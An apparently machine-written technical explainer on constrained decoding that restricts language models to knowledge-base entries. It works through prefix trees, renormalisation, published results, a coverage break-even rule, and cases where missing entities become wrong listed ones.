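# Hard output constraints in language models: suppressing errors versus excluding correct answers that are not listed

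## How a language model is held to a fixed knowledge base

Constrained decoding restricts the text a language model can generate. At each step, software blocks any continuation that cannot lead to a permitted output. One common use limits the model to the contents of a knowledge base, which is a stored collection of entities (people, places, companies), relations between them, and facts. Wikidata, Wikipedia's free companion database, is the usual example. This constraint prevents the model from inventing entries, but it also excludes correct answers that the knowledge base lacks.

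Šakota and West (2025), in *Combining Constrained and Unconstrained Decoding via Boosting*, give an example in which a constraint fixes one error and introduces another. Without the constraint, their model extracted two facts from a short text that mentions PepsiCo. The first, that Carol Dollard's employer is PepsiCo, was correct. The second had the right entities but called the relation "produces", a name the knowledge base does not use. With the constraint, the model used the proper relation name, "product or material produced", but made the first fact wrong by replacing Carol Dollard, who has no entry in the knowledge base, with Carol Douglas, who has one.

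The task in the example, closed information extraction, is to extract from a text all the facts whose entities and relations are in a given knowledge base. Each fact is a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Carol Dollard, employer, PepsiCo). An answer is listed if the knowledge base contains it and unlisted if it does not, regardless of whether it is true.

### Tokens and decoding

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given an input x and the tokens written so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole output y with N tokens is the product of these steps:

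p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(y_N | y₁ … y_N₋₁, x)

Decoding turns these probabilities into text. Scoring every possible output and keeping the best would take far too long, so systems search only some of the outputs. Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps the n best partial outputs at each step and extends all of them.

Suchanek's lecture slides, *Constrained Decoding*, give an example in which greedy search and beam search produce different outputs. After "Josephine Baker", the word "was" has probability 0.3 and "emigrated" has 0.2. Greedy search picks "was" and ends with "was born in America", which has a total probability of 0.018. Beam search with a width of two keeps both words and finds "emigrated to France", which has a probability of 0.02. But beam search still ranks partial outputs only by what they already contain, not by how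 they can continue, and this limitation matters more when the output is constrained.

### Building the constraint

The builder first gives each entry in the list a unique name in ordinary text. Wikipedia titles work well because they already distinguish namesakes, as in "Tool (band)". The tokenizer then splits each name into a sequence of tokens, and an end marker closes the sequence. All the sequences go into a prefix tree, or trie, which stores shared beginnings once. The software finds the allowed next tokens by following the tokens written so far from the root of the tree and looking at the branches from the node it reaches.

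This example uses five country names adapted from Suchanek's slides: France, Republic of Albania, Republic of Angola, Republic of the Congo, and Republic of the Marshall Islands. If each word is one token, the root of the prefix tree has two branches, "France" and "Republic". Only "of" can follow "Republic", and "Albania", "Angola" or "the" can follow "Republic of". "Republic of the" continues with "Congo" or "Marshall", and only "Islands" can follow "Marshall". Only the end marker can follow a complete name.

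At each step the software looks up the allowed set A for the current prefix and rewrites the model's probabilities:

p_c(t | prefix) = p(t | prefix) / Z if t is in A, and 0 otherwise

Z is the sum of the model's probabilities over the allowed tokens, so dividing each of those probabilities by Z (renormalising) makes them add up to one again. Programmers usually work with log probabilities and set those of the forbidden tokens to minus infinity. The decoder picks a token, moves down the tree, and repeats until it reaches an end marker. The model does not change and need not have been trained on the list, so an operator can swap the list without retraining the model.

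Suppose the correct answer to a question is France, but the model is more likely to output the formal "Republic of France", which is not one of the five names. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Text so far | Allowed next tokens, with the model's probabilities | After renormalising |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | Republic 0.60, France 0.20 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| Republic | of 1.00 | 1.00 |
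| Republic of | Albania 0.02, Angola 0.01, the 0.01 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 |
| France | end marker 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Republic of Albania | end marker 1.00 | 1.00 |

Greedy search picks "Republic". The constraint then forces "of" and blocks the word the search would otherwise have chosen next, so the output is "Republic of Albania". This answer is wrong, even though the correct one was on the list.

A beam of two keeps "France" as a candidate, and the winner then depends on the division by Z. Without the division, "France" scores 0.20 and "Republic of Albania" scores 0.60 × 1.00 × 0.02 = 0.012, so the right answer wins. With the division, "Republic of Albania" wins because it scores 0.75 × 1.00 × 0.50 = 0.375 and "France" scores 0.25. Renormalising hides the low probability that the model gave to every allowed continuation of "Republic of".

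De Cao, Izacard and colleagues (2020), in *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval*, tried masking with and without renormalising and found it more effective without. The arithmetic above may explain why. Other systems do renormalise, so it helps to check which method each implementation uses when comparing two. Under greedy search the choice makes no difference, because dividing by Z doesn't change the order of the allowed tokens.

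### From entity names to whole triplets

De Cao and colleagues built GENRE, the first system to find entities by generating their names. Earlier systems treated the task as classification. They stored a numerical vector for every entity, about 24 gigabytes for Wikipedia's six million pages, and picked the vector closest to the input. GENRE needs only the prefix tree of titles, which has six million leaves and 17 million internal nodes and takes up about 600 megabytes. Its search time depends on the number of beams and the length of the names (six tokens on average), not on the number of entities.

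Adding an entity to the knowledge base means adding its name. De Cao and colleagues tested this on 50 Wikipedia articles created after GENRE's training data ended. GENRE correctly identified all 19 entities that the text referred to by the article's exact title, and 14 of the other 31. Much of its accuracy comes from the names themselves. When the researchers trained the same model to output arbitrary numbers instead of titles, accuracy fell by 20.3 points on average.

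*Multilingual Autoregressive Entity Linking* (De Cao and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to many languages. *GenIE* (Josifoski, De Cao and colleagues, 2022) extended it from single names to facts by applying it to closed information extraction. A single tree of all possible facts would be impractical. The list has 5,891,959 entities and 857 relations, and any entity can be a subject or object, which gives about 3 × 10¹⁶ possible triplets (the paper gives a lower figure, about 10¹⁵).

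GenIE therefore constrains its output at two levels. An outer rule fixes the order of the markers: subject, relation, object, and end of triplet. Within each slot, an inner rule limits the output to names in one of two ordinary prefix trees, one for entities and one for relations. Together the names take up about 200 megabytes.

Both teams measured what the constraint contributes by switching it off, and their results need three standard measures. Precision is the share of a system's outputs that are correct. Recall is the share of the correct answers that the system outputs. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

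F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a text expresses four facts and a system outputs five triplets, three of them correct, then precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.67. A triplet counts as correct only if all three of its parts are correct. Over many documents, micro scores pool all the triplets before dividing, so common relations affect the result most. Macro scores average the precision and recall of each relation, so a rare relation counts as much as a common one.

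GENRE's average micro F1 across six entity tests was 79.6 with no constraint, 85.1 when the model was limited to all Wikipedia titles, and 88.8 when it also had a short list of candidates for each mention. The constraint helped GenIE less, raising micro F1 on REBEL, its main test set, from 66.2 to 68.9 and macro F1 from 28.2 to 30.5.

Both sets of figures come from data filtered to match the knowledge base. De Cao and colleagues kept only mentions whose entity is in Wikipedia, and Josifoski and colleagues dropped the 3.4% of REBEL's texts whose triplets involved an entity without a Wikipedia page. Coverage, the share of correct answers that are listed, was therefore complete by design, so the experiments could measure the errors that the constraint corrects but not the correct answers that it blocks.

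### Large lists in 2026

The basic method has hardly changed. *NaviGATE* (2026), which answers queries over knowledge graphs (knowledge bases represented as networks of entities), still builds a tree of all tokenized entity names, each with an end marker. At each step, it sets the score of every token that would not continue a name in the tree to minus infinity. Recent engineering has focused on making the method faster.

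Xu and Bouyarmane (2026) report in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* that OpenAI's structured output feature accepts at most 1,000 permitted values and that Google's Gemini fails at around 120. They attribute low limits like these to general-purpose software that compiles a flat list of names the same way it compiles a complex grammar.

The replacement is a tree of characters, with the permitted tokens computed in advance for every node. This takes some care because one token can span several characters and therefore several branches. Preparing a list of 100,000 entries takes 67 milliseconds, and finding the allowed tokens takes 0.65 microseconds per step. For fewer than about 1,000 entries, a GENRE-style tree of tokens is quicker to build. At 10,000 entries, the token tree takes 369 milliseconds to build and the character tree takes 52.

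Much larger lists are already in production. *Vectorizing the Trie* (Su, Heldt and colleagues, 2026) describes a video recommender at YouTube that generates short token codes, each standing for one video, and may output only codes from a list of about 20 million recent uploads. Looking up the allowed tokens in a tree stored in ordinary computer memory added 31.3 milliseconds per step, more than twice the time the model needed. The engineers flattened the tree into a sparse table with one row per node. Each row lists the tokens allowed at that node and the node each token leads to. AI chips can read such a table in fixed-size blocks, and the added time dropped to 0.033 milliseconds per step, or 0.25% of the model's running time. The table takes up at most 1.8 gigabytes.

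For an organisation that runs its own model, then, the length of the list is seldom a reason to forgo a constraint.

### Constraining the parts or the whole fact

GenIE uses an entity-level constraint, which checks each part of a triplet separately. Every entity and every relation must be listed, but any combination of them is allowed. Josifoski and colleagues illustrate their system with the sentence "US president Biden was born in Pennsylvania." The constraint allows (Joe Biden, place of birth, Pennsylvania), but it also allows (Joe Biden, place of birth, California) and (Joe Biden, place of death, Pennsylvania). The choice among them depends only on the model's probabilities.

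A fact-level constraint puts whole stored facts into the tree, so once the model has written a subject and a relation, it can only choose an object that the knowledge base records for that pair. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) does this for question answering. Its system starts from the entities in the question, collects chains of connected facts up to a set length, writes each chain as a sentence, and builds a tree from the sentences. *Decoding on Graphs* (2024) restricts each fact the model writes to a small part of the graph around the question and widens that part as the reasoning proceeds. The trees can be very large; *ReFactX* (Pozzi, Palmonari and colleagues, 2025) indexes 800 million Wikidata facts in advance.

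| Fact | Entity-level constraint | Fact-level constraint |
|---|---|---|
| True, all parts listed, stored as a fact | allowed | allowed |
| True, all parts listed, not stored as a fact | allowed | excluded |
| True, at least one part unlisted | excluded | excluded |
| False, all parts listed | allowed | excluded, unless the knowledge base stores the error |

The choice between them usually depends on the second row. A team that reads news reports to add facts to a knowledge base needs triplets that nobody has stored yet, and a fact-level constraint would limit the model to triplets already in it. The fourth row matters more for a team answering questions from a trusted and well-filled database, because an entity-level constraint doesn't stop the model from falsely pairing two real names.

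The third row also covers more than missing people and companies. GenIE's list contains only entities, so GenIE cannot output a date of birth or a number of employees, even when the text states it plainly. Luo and colleagues' method also misses stored facts that are further from the question's entities than its chains reach.

### Membership and truth

A hard constraint, meaning a rule that no output can break, guarantees that the finished output is on the list. This guarantee comes from the tree alone, so it holds for weak and strong models alike, provided the mask is exact. One of the faster alternatives that Su and colleagues tested stores the permitted beginnings in a compressed form and lets through 2.1% false positives, so the output is very likely, but not certain, to be on the list.

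The guarantee also covers only the text generated under the mask. In Luo and colleagues' system, the model writes a chain of facts under the constraint, then returns to normal generation to propose an answer. A second, general model reads several such chains and writes the final answer. Luo and colleagues describe the result as "zero reasoning hallucination", by which they mean that the chains can be found in the knowledge graph, but the system does not force the final answer to follow from those chains.

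Whether a listed output is true depends on the knowledge base. Luo and colleagues treat stored facts as reliable because they are "usually verified". That is a reasonable working assumption for a curated source, but a weak one for a collection that is out of date or that software filled automatically. Under an entity-level constraint, even a perfect knowledge base would not prevent false outputs, because the model can combine its entries wrongly.

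Restricting a model to listed answers can help with wording, but it does not ensure that the model chooses the right answer. Asked what the Washington Square Arch is made of, an unconstrained model may answer "marble", which a strict comparison with the reference answer marks as wrong. In *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025), the same model gives the expected "Tuckahoe marble" when restricted to listed names. Xu and Bouyarmane had Qwen3-8B sort the questions in TREC, a public test set, into a fixed list of categories. With the constraint on, every answer was a valid category, and 41.6% were correct.

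In the extreme case, a model held to the tree of five countries will name a country even when asked who painted the Mona Lisa, because every path from the root ends in one of the five names. It cannot reply that none of them fits unless the builder adds that reply to the list.

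## Deciding whether a constraint will raise or lower accuracy

A constraint rules out every correct answer that is not on the list, so it can only lower accuracy on questions whose answer is unlisted. On questions whose answer is listed, it usually raises accuracy, and under certain conditions it provably cannot reduce it. Whether to impose a constraint depends on how much it improves accuracy on questions with listed answers and how common questions with unlisted answers are.

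### Why a constraint does no harm when the right answer is listed

*Constrained Decoding: Harmful or Beneficial?* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model that samples its answer, picking each token at random according to its own probabilities, is at least as likely to be right with a constraint as without one, provided that the right answer satisfies the constraint. The prompt, the expected output format and any reasoning before the answer must also be the same with and without the constraint.

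The proof follows the right answer, y*, token by token. If y* is listed, the constraint forbids none of its N tokens, so its probability changes only through renormalising, the division by Z at each step:

p_c(y* | x) = p(y* | x) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_N)

Each Z is a sum of some of the model's probabilities, so it is at most 1, and dividing by it cannot lower the result. The chance of a right answer stays the same if the constraint removes no probability along the path of y* and rises if it removes any.

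In the five-country example, the chance of "France" rises from 0.20 to 0.25, but the chance of "Republic of Albania" rises much more, from 0.012 to 0.375. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only the right answer and doesn't limit how much a wrong one can gain.

If y* is unlisted, the constraint forbids its next token at some step, which makes that factor and the whole product zero, however confident the model was. Nguyen and colleagues consider their condition easy to meet because many constraints fix only the format and let the answer take any value. A knowledge base restricts the answer itself, so the condition holds only for questions the knowledge base covers.

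The condition also applies to exact strings, so the guarantee holds only if the constraint allows every wording that the marker accepts. A person marking the country question would accept "Republic of France", which the tree forbids. The unconstrained model could therefore be right with a probability of up to 0.78, against 0.25 under the constraint. Nguyen and colleagues encountered this problem with JSON, a text format for data that programs read. Some models wrapped their JSON in code-block marks, which many scorers accept but the constraint did not allow.

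Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, tested a more extreme case. They asked models questions about a passage, using a prompt written for plain-text answers, but forced the output into JSON. In this setup, the base version of Mistral-7B, an open model, scored 4.6%. It scored 64.7% with the same prompt and no constraint, and 71.5% with the constraint and a prompt written for JSON. In the first case, the constraint blocked the plain-text answers that the prompt was written to elicit.

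Schall and de Melo also found that models trained to follow instructions often did worse under a JSON constraint, even with a suitable prompt. Phi-3, for example, fell from 72.8% to 63.2%. This does not contradict the proof, because the prompt and the format differed between the two conditions. The scoring also counted an answer as correct if the right phrase appeared anywhere in it, which favours longer text. Their results show that switching a model to JSON can lower its accuracy, but they do not isolate the effect of blocking tokens.

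The guarantee does not cover constraints on the reasoning. When Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", accuracy generally rose, but one model's accuracy fell by 6.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems. It is safer to let the model reason freely and constrain only the answer.

### Greedy search, beam search and lists of facts

The proof is about sampling, but the result also holds for greedy search, which systems that choose from a list often use and which Nguyen and colleagues used in most of their experiments. Suppose greedy search without a constraint writes the right answer, and that answer is listed. Each of its tokens was the most probable in the whole vocabulary at its step. The constraint allows all of these tokens, so each is still the most probable choice, and constrained greedy search writes the same answer. The constraint can turn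 wrong answers into right ones, but it cannot make a right answer wrong if that answer is listed.

A tree of tokens can block even a listed name, because it stores only one way of splitting each name and the model may spell it with different tokens. This seems to be rare, since Xu and Bouyarmane compared such a tree with one that allows every split and got identical outputs in all 400 trials.

Beam search has no such guarantee, because whether an answer stays in the beam depends on its competitors, which a constraint can change. Suppose the five-country model now assigns 0.70 to "Republic" and 0.30 to "France" at the first step, and "France" is correct. After "Republic of", the model spreads most of its probability over many countries outside the tree, none of them above 0.10. The allowed tokens keep their earlier probabilities of 0.02 for Albania and 0.01 for each of the other two.

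Without a constraint, a beam search of width two returns the correct answer, "France", with a score of 0.30, because no name beginning with "Republic of" scores more than 0.07. With the constraint and renormalisation, "Republic of Albania" scores 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35, so the search returns it instead, even though "France" is also on the list.

Leaving out the division by Z prevents this failure but not others. For example, blocking a forbidden candidate frees a place in the beam, and the listed candidate that takes it may later push out the right answer. Only an exhaustive search without the division would restore the guarantee, because the most probable output overall, if it is listed, is also the most probable listed output.

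A wide beam may make such losses rare. *SIDScope* (2026) reports a test with 500 target products and a beam of 50, on a recommender that generates short codes for products. Free search found 35 of the targets, and constrained search found the same 35 and four more. Both searches placed 4.2% of the targets in the top 20 results, so the four extra targets ranked too low to matter much.

Beam search is also less dependable when a question has several right answers. *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval* (2025) proves that, when few candidates are relevant, beam search can miss many of the right answers even if it always ranks one of them first.

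The guarantee also does not fully cover closed information extraction, because the proof concerns only the chance of getting one exact output, and this task scores each fact in the output separately. Suppose a constraint raises the share of texts with a perfect extraction from 10% to 12% but lowers the average F1 on the remaining texts from 0.60 to 0.50. The overall average F1 then falls from 0.64 to 0.56. In the PepsiCo example, the constraint corrected one triplet and spoiled the other, which a guarantee about complete outputs cannot rule out.

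### A break-even rule

For questions with a single answer, four numbers decide whether a constraint pays:

- c is the list's coverage of the right answers.
- a is the accuracy of the constrained model on questions with a listed answer.
- u1 is the accuracy of the unconstrained model on the same questions.
- u2 is the accuracy of the unconstrained model on questions with an unlisted answer.

The constrained model is never right on an unlisted answer, so its overall accuracy is c × a. The unconstrained model's overall accuracy is c × u1 + (1 − c) × u2. Subtracting one from the other shows that the constraint wins when

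c(a − u1) > (1 − c)u2

The left side is what the constraint gains on listed answers, and the right side is what it loses on unlisted ones. Under the conditions of the no-harm result, a is at least as large as u1, so the left side cannot be negative. Solving for c gives the break-even coverage:

c = u2 / (a − u1 + u2)

As an illustration with invented numbers, take a = 0.70, u1 = 0.60 and u2 = 0.35. Break-even coverage is 0.35 / 0.45, or about 0.78. For 1,000 questions, the results on either side of that point are:

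| | Coverage 0.90 | Coverage 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a listed answer | 900 | 700 |
| Right with the constraint | 630 | 490 |
| Right without it, listed answers | 540 | 420 |
| Right without it, unlisted answers | 35 | 105 |
| Right without it, total | 575 | 525 |
| Effect of the constraint | +55 | −35 |

The constraint raises accuracy on listed answers by ten points in both columns. A team that tested it only on listed answers would see this gain but miss the loss in the second column.

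A team that already knows u, the unconstrained model's overall accuracy on the team's inputs, can use a shorter test. The constraint raises accuracy when c × a is greater than u, so coverage must exceed u / a. The list must be nearly complete if the unconstrained model does well, because u is then close to a, but even a list with many gaps can help if the model does badly.

### When a wrong answer costs more than a missing one

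The rule so far counts wrong answers and blanks as equal failures, but a wrong entry in a medical record or a company database may do more damage than a blank. An unconstrained model sometimes leaves a question unanswered, for example by replying that it doesn't know. A model restricted to a list with no such option always answers, so all its failures are wrong answers.

Let w be the cost of a wrong answer, m the cost of a missing one, and d the share of questions that the unconstrained model leaves unanswered. The constrained model's average cost is w(1 − ca), and the unconstrained model's is w(1 − u − d) + md. The constraint is cheaper when

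ca − u > (1 − m/w)d

If a wrong answer and a missing one carry the same penalty, the right side is zero and the condition reduces to the earlier rule. In the example with coverage of 0.90, the constraint gains 55 right answers per 1,000 questions. Suppose the unconstrained model leaves 200 questions unanswered and gets 225 wrong, while the constrained model gets 370 wrong. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer and 1 for a missing one, the total is 875 for the unconstrained model and 1,110 for the constrained one, even though the constrained model gives more right answers. The constraint does worse overall once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 1.4 times the penalty for a missing one.

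The value of an unlisted answer also depends on the database receiving it. A database that accepts only existing entries will reject a correct unlisted answer, so the 105 such answers in the second column of the table become missing answers. The constrained model then gives more usable correct answers, 490 against 420, even at the lower coverage. But it also puts a wrong answer in the database for each of the 300 questions whose correct answer is unlisted, where the unconstrained model would often have left the answer missing.

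### Results with complete lists

Most published gains come from tests in which the right answer always satisfies the constraint. These tests estimate a − u1, the gain on listed answers, but not the loss on unlisted ones.

Nguyen and colleagues tested open models on arithmetic, competition mathematics and a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four or eight names. They distinguished format constraints from "validity constraints", which use knowledge of the task to exclude impossible answers. In the puzzle, the answer had to have exactly four or eight letters. Every correct answer meets this requirement, so the constraint excludes none of them.

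Adding the validity constraint raised Llama3-8B's accuracy on the four-name puzzle from 53.6% to 71.0%, the largest gain in the study. The much stronger Qwen3.5-27B rose only from 94.7% to 95.7%. Many of the corrections fixed copying errors. In one case, the model listed the letters o, y, a and a in its reasoning, but its unconstrained answer was "oya", and the constraint restored the last letter. Fixing such errors is weak evidence that a model forced to choose among millions of names will choose well.

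A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to that situation. Four models classified film reviews as positive or negative. Restricting the models to the words "Positive" and "Negative" left accuracy almost unchanged. Banning those two words and allowing only alternatives such as "Good", "Impressive", "Bad" and "Critical" lowered accuracy by 5.6 to 9.2 points, although each review still had suitable words on the list. A list can therefore reduce accuracy by omitting the wording a model would otherwise use, even when it contains an answer with nearly the same meaning.

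Xu and Bouyarmane tested six models on selecting from fixed lists of 42 to 150 categories, using four public datasets of questions and customer requests. They report that a constrained method had the highest accuracy in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. That count uses the best of several methods, including some that let the model reason first. In the results printed for five of the models, adding the constraint to the same prompt raised accuracy in 14 of 20 combinations, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in four.

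The four falls are surprising, because the categories were fixed, the search was greedy and the prompts were identical. The largest was on CLINC150, a set of virtual assistant requests, where Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped from 72.4% to 63.0%. Gemma3 12B dropped from 87.6% to 83.0% on the same set, although 99.6% of its unconstrained answers counted as valid. If those answers had matched the list exactly, greedy search would have reproduced them under the constraint, and accuracy could have fallen by at most 0.4 points.

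The scoring probably explains this result. Xu and Bouyarmane matched each unconstrained output to the closest category before marking it, so small differences in wording did not count against it. The constrained model had to follow the tree exactly, so an opening space or capital letter that the tree forbids could be enough to push it onto another path. Before deploying a constraint, it is worth checking that the tree accepts the model's usual way of starting an answer.

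Coverage in these datasets is complete or nearly complete. The paper says that one of them, Banking77, has 76 categories in some places and 77 in others, so that list may lack one. The results can still show how complete a list would need to be. The last column below gives u / a, assuming the unconstrained model would do as well on unlisted answers as on listed ones.

| Model and dataset | Unconstrained | Constrained | Break-even coverage |
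|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Banking77 | 4.8% | 24.8% | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B, TREC | 23.0% | 37.6% | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-8B, Banking77 | 48.8% | 56.8% | 0.86 |
| gpt-oss-20b, TREC | 67.5% | 72.9% | 0.93 |
| Gemma3 12B, CLINC150 | 87.6% | 83.0% | none |

For the weakest model, a list with a fifth of the correct answers would be enough for the constraint to raise accuracy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b would need a list more than nine-tenths complete. If unlisted answers are more obscure than listed ones, the unconstrained model will do worse on them and these thresholds will be lower. But models have improved quickly, and a constraint that raised accuracy with an older model may not do so with its successor.

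Complete coverage does not guarantee higher accuracy. Xu and Bouyarmane also tried the full list of 74,719 American medical diagnosis codes, and their system's accuracy was zero both with and without the constraint. Letting the model reason before it gives a constrained answer sometimes helps. It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 41.6% to 63.1% on TREC but lowered Gemma3 12B's from 63.7% to 58.2%.

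### Shortlists

A system can also build a shorter list for each question. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues tested this in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*. They wrote 19,137 questions from facts in YAGO, a cleaned-up knowledge base derived from Wikidata, and used F1 scores because many questions have several correct answers.

| Model | No constraint | Tree of 3.6 million entities | Shortlist for each question |
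|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8 | 29.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32.3 | 35.8 | 46.0 |

The larger model gained 3.5 points from the full tree and another 10.2 from the shortlist. Some of the improvement came from changes in wording, as with "Tuckahoe marble", and some from changes in the answer itself. For example, when asked for the language of an Indian television series, the unconstrained model answered Punjabi, and the constrained model correctly answered Hindi.

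The right answers in this test are always on the shortlist, because the questions come from YAGO and each shortlist contains everything that YAGO records as an object of the question's relation. For a question about what a monument is made of, the shortlist is every material that YAGO gives for anything. Choosing the shortlist requires knowing which relation the question is about, which is easy here because the questions were generated from templates. With questions from real users, software would have to work out the relation and would sometimes get it wrong.

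A shortlist that keeps only a share r of the listed right answers lowers coverage from c to c × r, so accuracy on the answers that remain must rise from a to more than a / r to make up for the loss. Xu and Bouyarmane report that shortlists of 20 candidates kept the right answer 87% of the time for medical codes and 97% for place names. In the earlier illustration, where a was 0.70, accuracy would have to rise above 0.80 for medical codes and above 0.72 for place names.

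Shortlisting raised Llama-3.1-70B's score by more than that, from 35.8 to 46.0. If F1 fell in proportion to the share of correct answers missing from the shortlist, the shortlist could omit about 22% of them before the full tree scored higher. El Hamdani and colleagues did not test an imperfect shortlist, so this is only a rough guide.

A milder alternative is to put the shortlist in the prompt and leave the output unconstrained. On questions with few enough candidates to fit, Llama-3.1-8B reached an F1 of 32.5 this way and 33.0 with the constraint. The prompt gave higher recall but lower precision. Smaller models did much worse with the prompt alone. Showing a capable model the list may therefore bring most of the constraint's benefit while still allowing unlisted answers.

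### Results with an incomplete list

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Governs Accuracy*, measured both sides of the trade-off. Their system reads scanned words in Manchu, a language of China's Qing dynasty. It is not a language model, but its constraint works in a similar way, because its beam search keeps only character sequences that begin a word in a dictionary of 29,024 entries. Manchu builds words by adding suffixes to roots, so any dictionary lacks many correct forms.

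| Test words | Coverage | Accuracy without constraint | Accuracy with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known root in a new form, by distinct word | 68.5% | 83.5% | 63.6% |
| Unknown root, by distinct word | 82.2% | 78.1% | 75.0% |
| All words, by image | 90.9% | 79.8% | 82.4% |
| Unknown root, by image | 97.6% | 77.3% | 88.0% |

"Known" here means that the root appeared in the training data. The constraint lowers accuracy at 82.2% coverage and raises it at 90.9%. Its accuracy on listed words is between 90% and 93% in every row, so most of the difference comes from coverage. Two of the rows describe the same images counted in different ways. The dictionary contains 82.2% of the distinct words with unknown roots, but those words include the common ones and account for 97.6% of the images. Coverage should therefore be counted over the inputs a system will receive, including repeats.

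Lengthening the list can raise accuracy when many correct answers are missing from it, but can lower accuracy when most are already there. Yu and colleagues generated new word forms by combining known roots and suffixes, and added the 250,000 most likely ones to the dictionary. Coverage of new forms of known roots rose from 68.5% to 97.0%, and accuracy rose from 63.6% to 86.3%, higher than without a constraint. For images of words with unknown roots, which the dictionary already covered well, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 86.8%. Adding all 510,000 generated forms lowered it to 81.5%, because nearly all the extra entries were wrong candidates for those images.

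A longer list raises c and lowers a, so both need measuring again whenever the list grows. How much the extra candidates lower accuracy also depends on the recogniser. Adding the 250,000 forms lowered accuracy on listed words by 6.5 points for a recogniser trained on a quarter of the data, and by 3.9 points for one trained on all of it.

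## How a missing answer turns into a wrong listed one

When the right answer is not listed, a constrained model could in principle output nothing. It often outputs a wrong listed answer instead, because the constraint checks only one token at a time. By the time the constraint blocks the right name, the model has already written its beginning and can only complete it as a listed name that begins the same way.

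### From Carol Dollard to Carol Douglas

In Šakota and West's PepsiCo example, the text names Carol Dollard, who has no entry in the knowledge base, and the constrained model wrote Carol Douglas instead. The table below shows how this can happen, using invented probabilities and treating each word as one token.

| Text so far | Model's probabilities | Allowed | After renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|
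| (start) | begin a triplet 0.98, end the output 0.02 | both | 0.98, 0.02 |
| Subject: | Carol 0.96, PepsiCo 0.04 | both | 0.96, 0.04 |
| Subject: Carol | Dollard 0.97, Douglas 0.002, other listed surnames 0.001, other unlisted words 0.027 | Douglas and the other listed surnames | Douglas 0.67, others 0.33 |

The constraint allows "Carol" because some listed people have that first name. At the next step it blocks "Dollard", which had 97% of the probability. The probabilities of the allowed tokens add up to only 0.003, and dividing by this sum raises "Douglas" from 0.002 to 0.67. Greedy search would pick "Douglas" even without the division. The model then adds the relation and company from the text to produce (Carol Douglas, employer, PepsiCo).

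Real tokenizers often split surnames into pieces, so the model may write part of the correct surname before the constraint blocks the rest. This could explain why the substitute here also begins with "Do".

One wrong name can also lead to several wrong triplets, because each new token depends on the text already written. For the full Wikipedia passage behind this example, the constrained output contained two triplets about Carol Douglas, one giving her employer and the other classing her as a human.

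### Why the model does not stop

The model can always return an empty output. Josifoski and colleagues define GenIE's output as a set of any number of triplets, including zero. *WebIE* (Whitehouse, Vania and colleagues, 2023) applies the same kind of constraint to sentences from the web and allows the output to end only at the first step or after a complete triplet. Once the model begins a triplet, it has to supply a subject, a relation and an object, and it cannot stop partway through a name.

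In the table, the model could have stopped at the first step, before anything had shown that the name was missing from the list, but it could no longer stop after "Carol".

A model that gave a high probability to stopping early would avoid some of these errors, but the usual training data makes models less likely to stop early. Šakota and West trained their base model on synthetic texts in which every fact is listed. The data's creators took sets of facts from Wikidata and had an OpenAI model write a text expressing exactly the facts in each set. Whenever such a text names a person's employer, the target output contains the matching triplet. The model therefore learns to write a triplet for every fact before ending the output.

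Šakota and West made this choice because the model would probably learn to drop triplets at random if the target outputs left out some facts and nothing in the text explained why.

To measure the effect of training data, Whitehouse and colleagues trained some models on REBEL, the Wikipedia dataset used for GenIE, in which every text contains facts, and others on their own dataset, in which half the sentences contain none. When tested on sentences without facts, the REBEL models produced triplets every time, although the constraint allowed an empty output. The models trained only on the new dataset correctly returned nothing for 88% to 95% of these sentences.

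The constraint made little difference to this behaviour. A multilingual model trained on the new dataset returned nothing for 96.1% of the English sentences without facts with the constraint on, and for 95.7% with it off. But a sentence with nothing to extract is a clearer signal to stop than one that plainly states an unlisted person's employer, so these results do not show how often the better-trained models would have skipped Carol Dollard.

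### Similar names and unrelated facts

Carol Douglas is a wrong answer, but it resembles the right one. Šakota and West also found triplets unrelated to the text, which were the more common error in their sample of Wikipedia passages.

Another example of a similar name comes from a passage about a gunfighter called Slaughter, who carried a six-shooter, a shotgun and a Henry rifle and played poker through the night. Without the constraint, the model made up the name "Slaughter (poker)". With it, the model wrote "Slaughter (band)", the name of an American rock group, and listed a shotgun, a rifle and a Henry rifle as the band's armament. The two names are identical up to the bracket, so the constraint probably blocked "poker" and left "band" as the most likely continuation.

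In this case, unlike Carol Dollard's, the right answer may have been on the list. The gunfighter, John Horton Slaughter, has his own Wikipedia article, so the knowledge base may have contained him under a name that begins with "John". If so, the model could not reach that name after starting with "Slaughter".

The Boomerang Nebula passage describes how two astronomers, Keith Taylor and Mike Scarrott, named the nebula in 1980 after observing it from the Siding Spring Observatory. The unconstrained output had four triplets, which gave the observatory, the boomerang as the source of the name, and the two astronomers as discoverers. The constrained output had only unrelated triplets, which gave the nebula's "astronomical filter" as visual perception, its "parent astronomical body" as the Sun, and visual perception as a subclass of perception.

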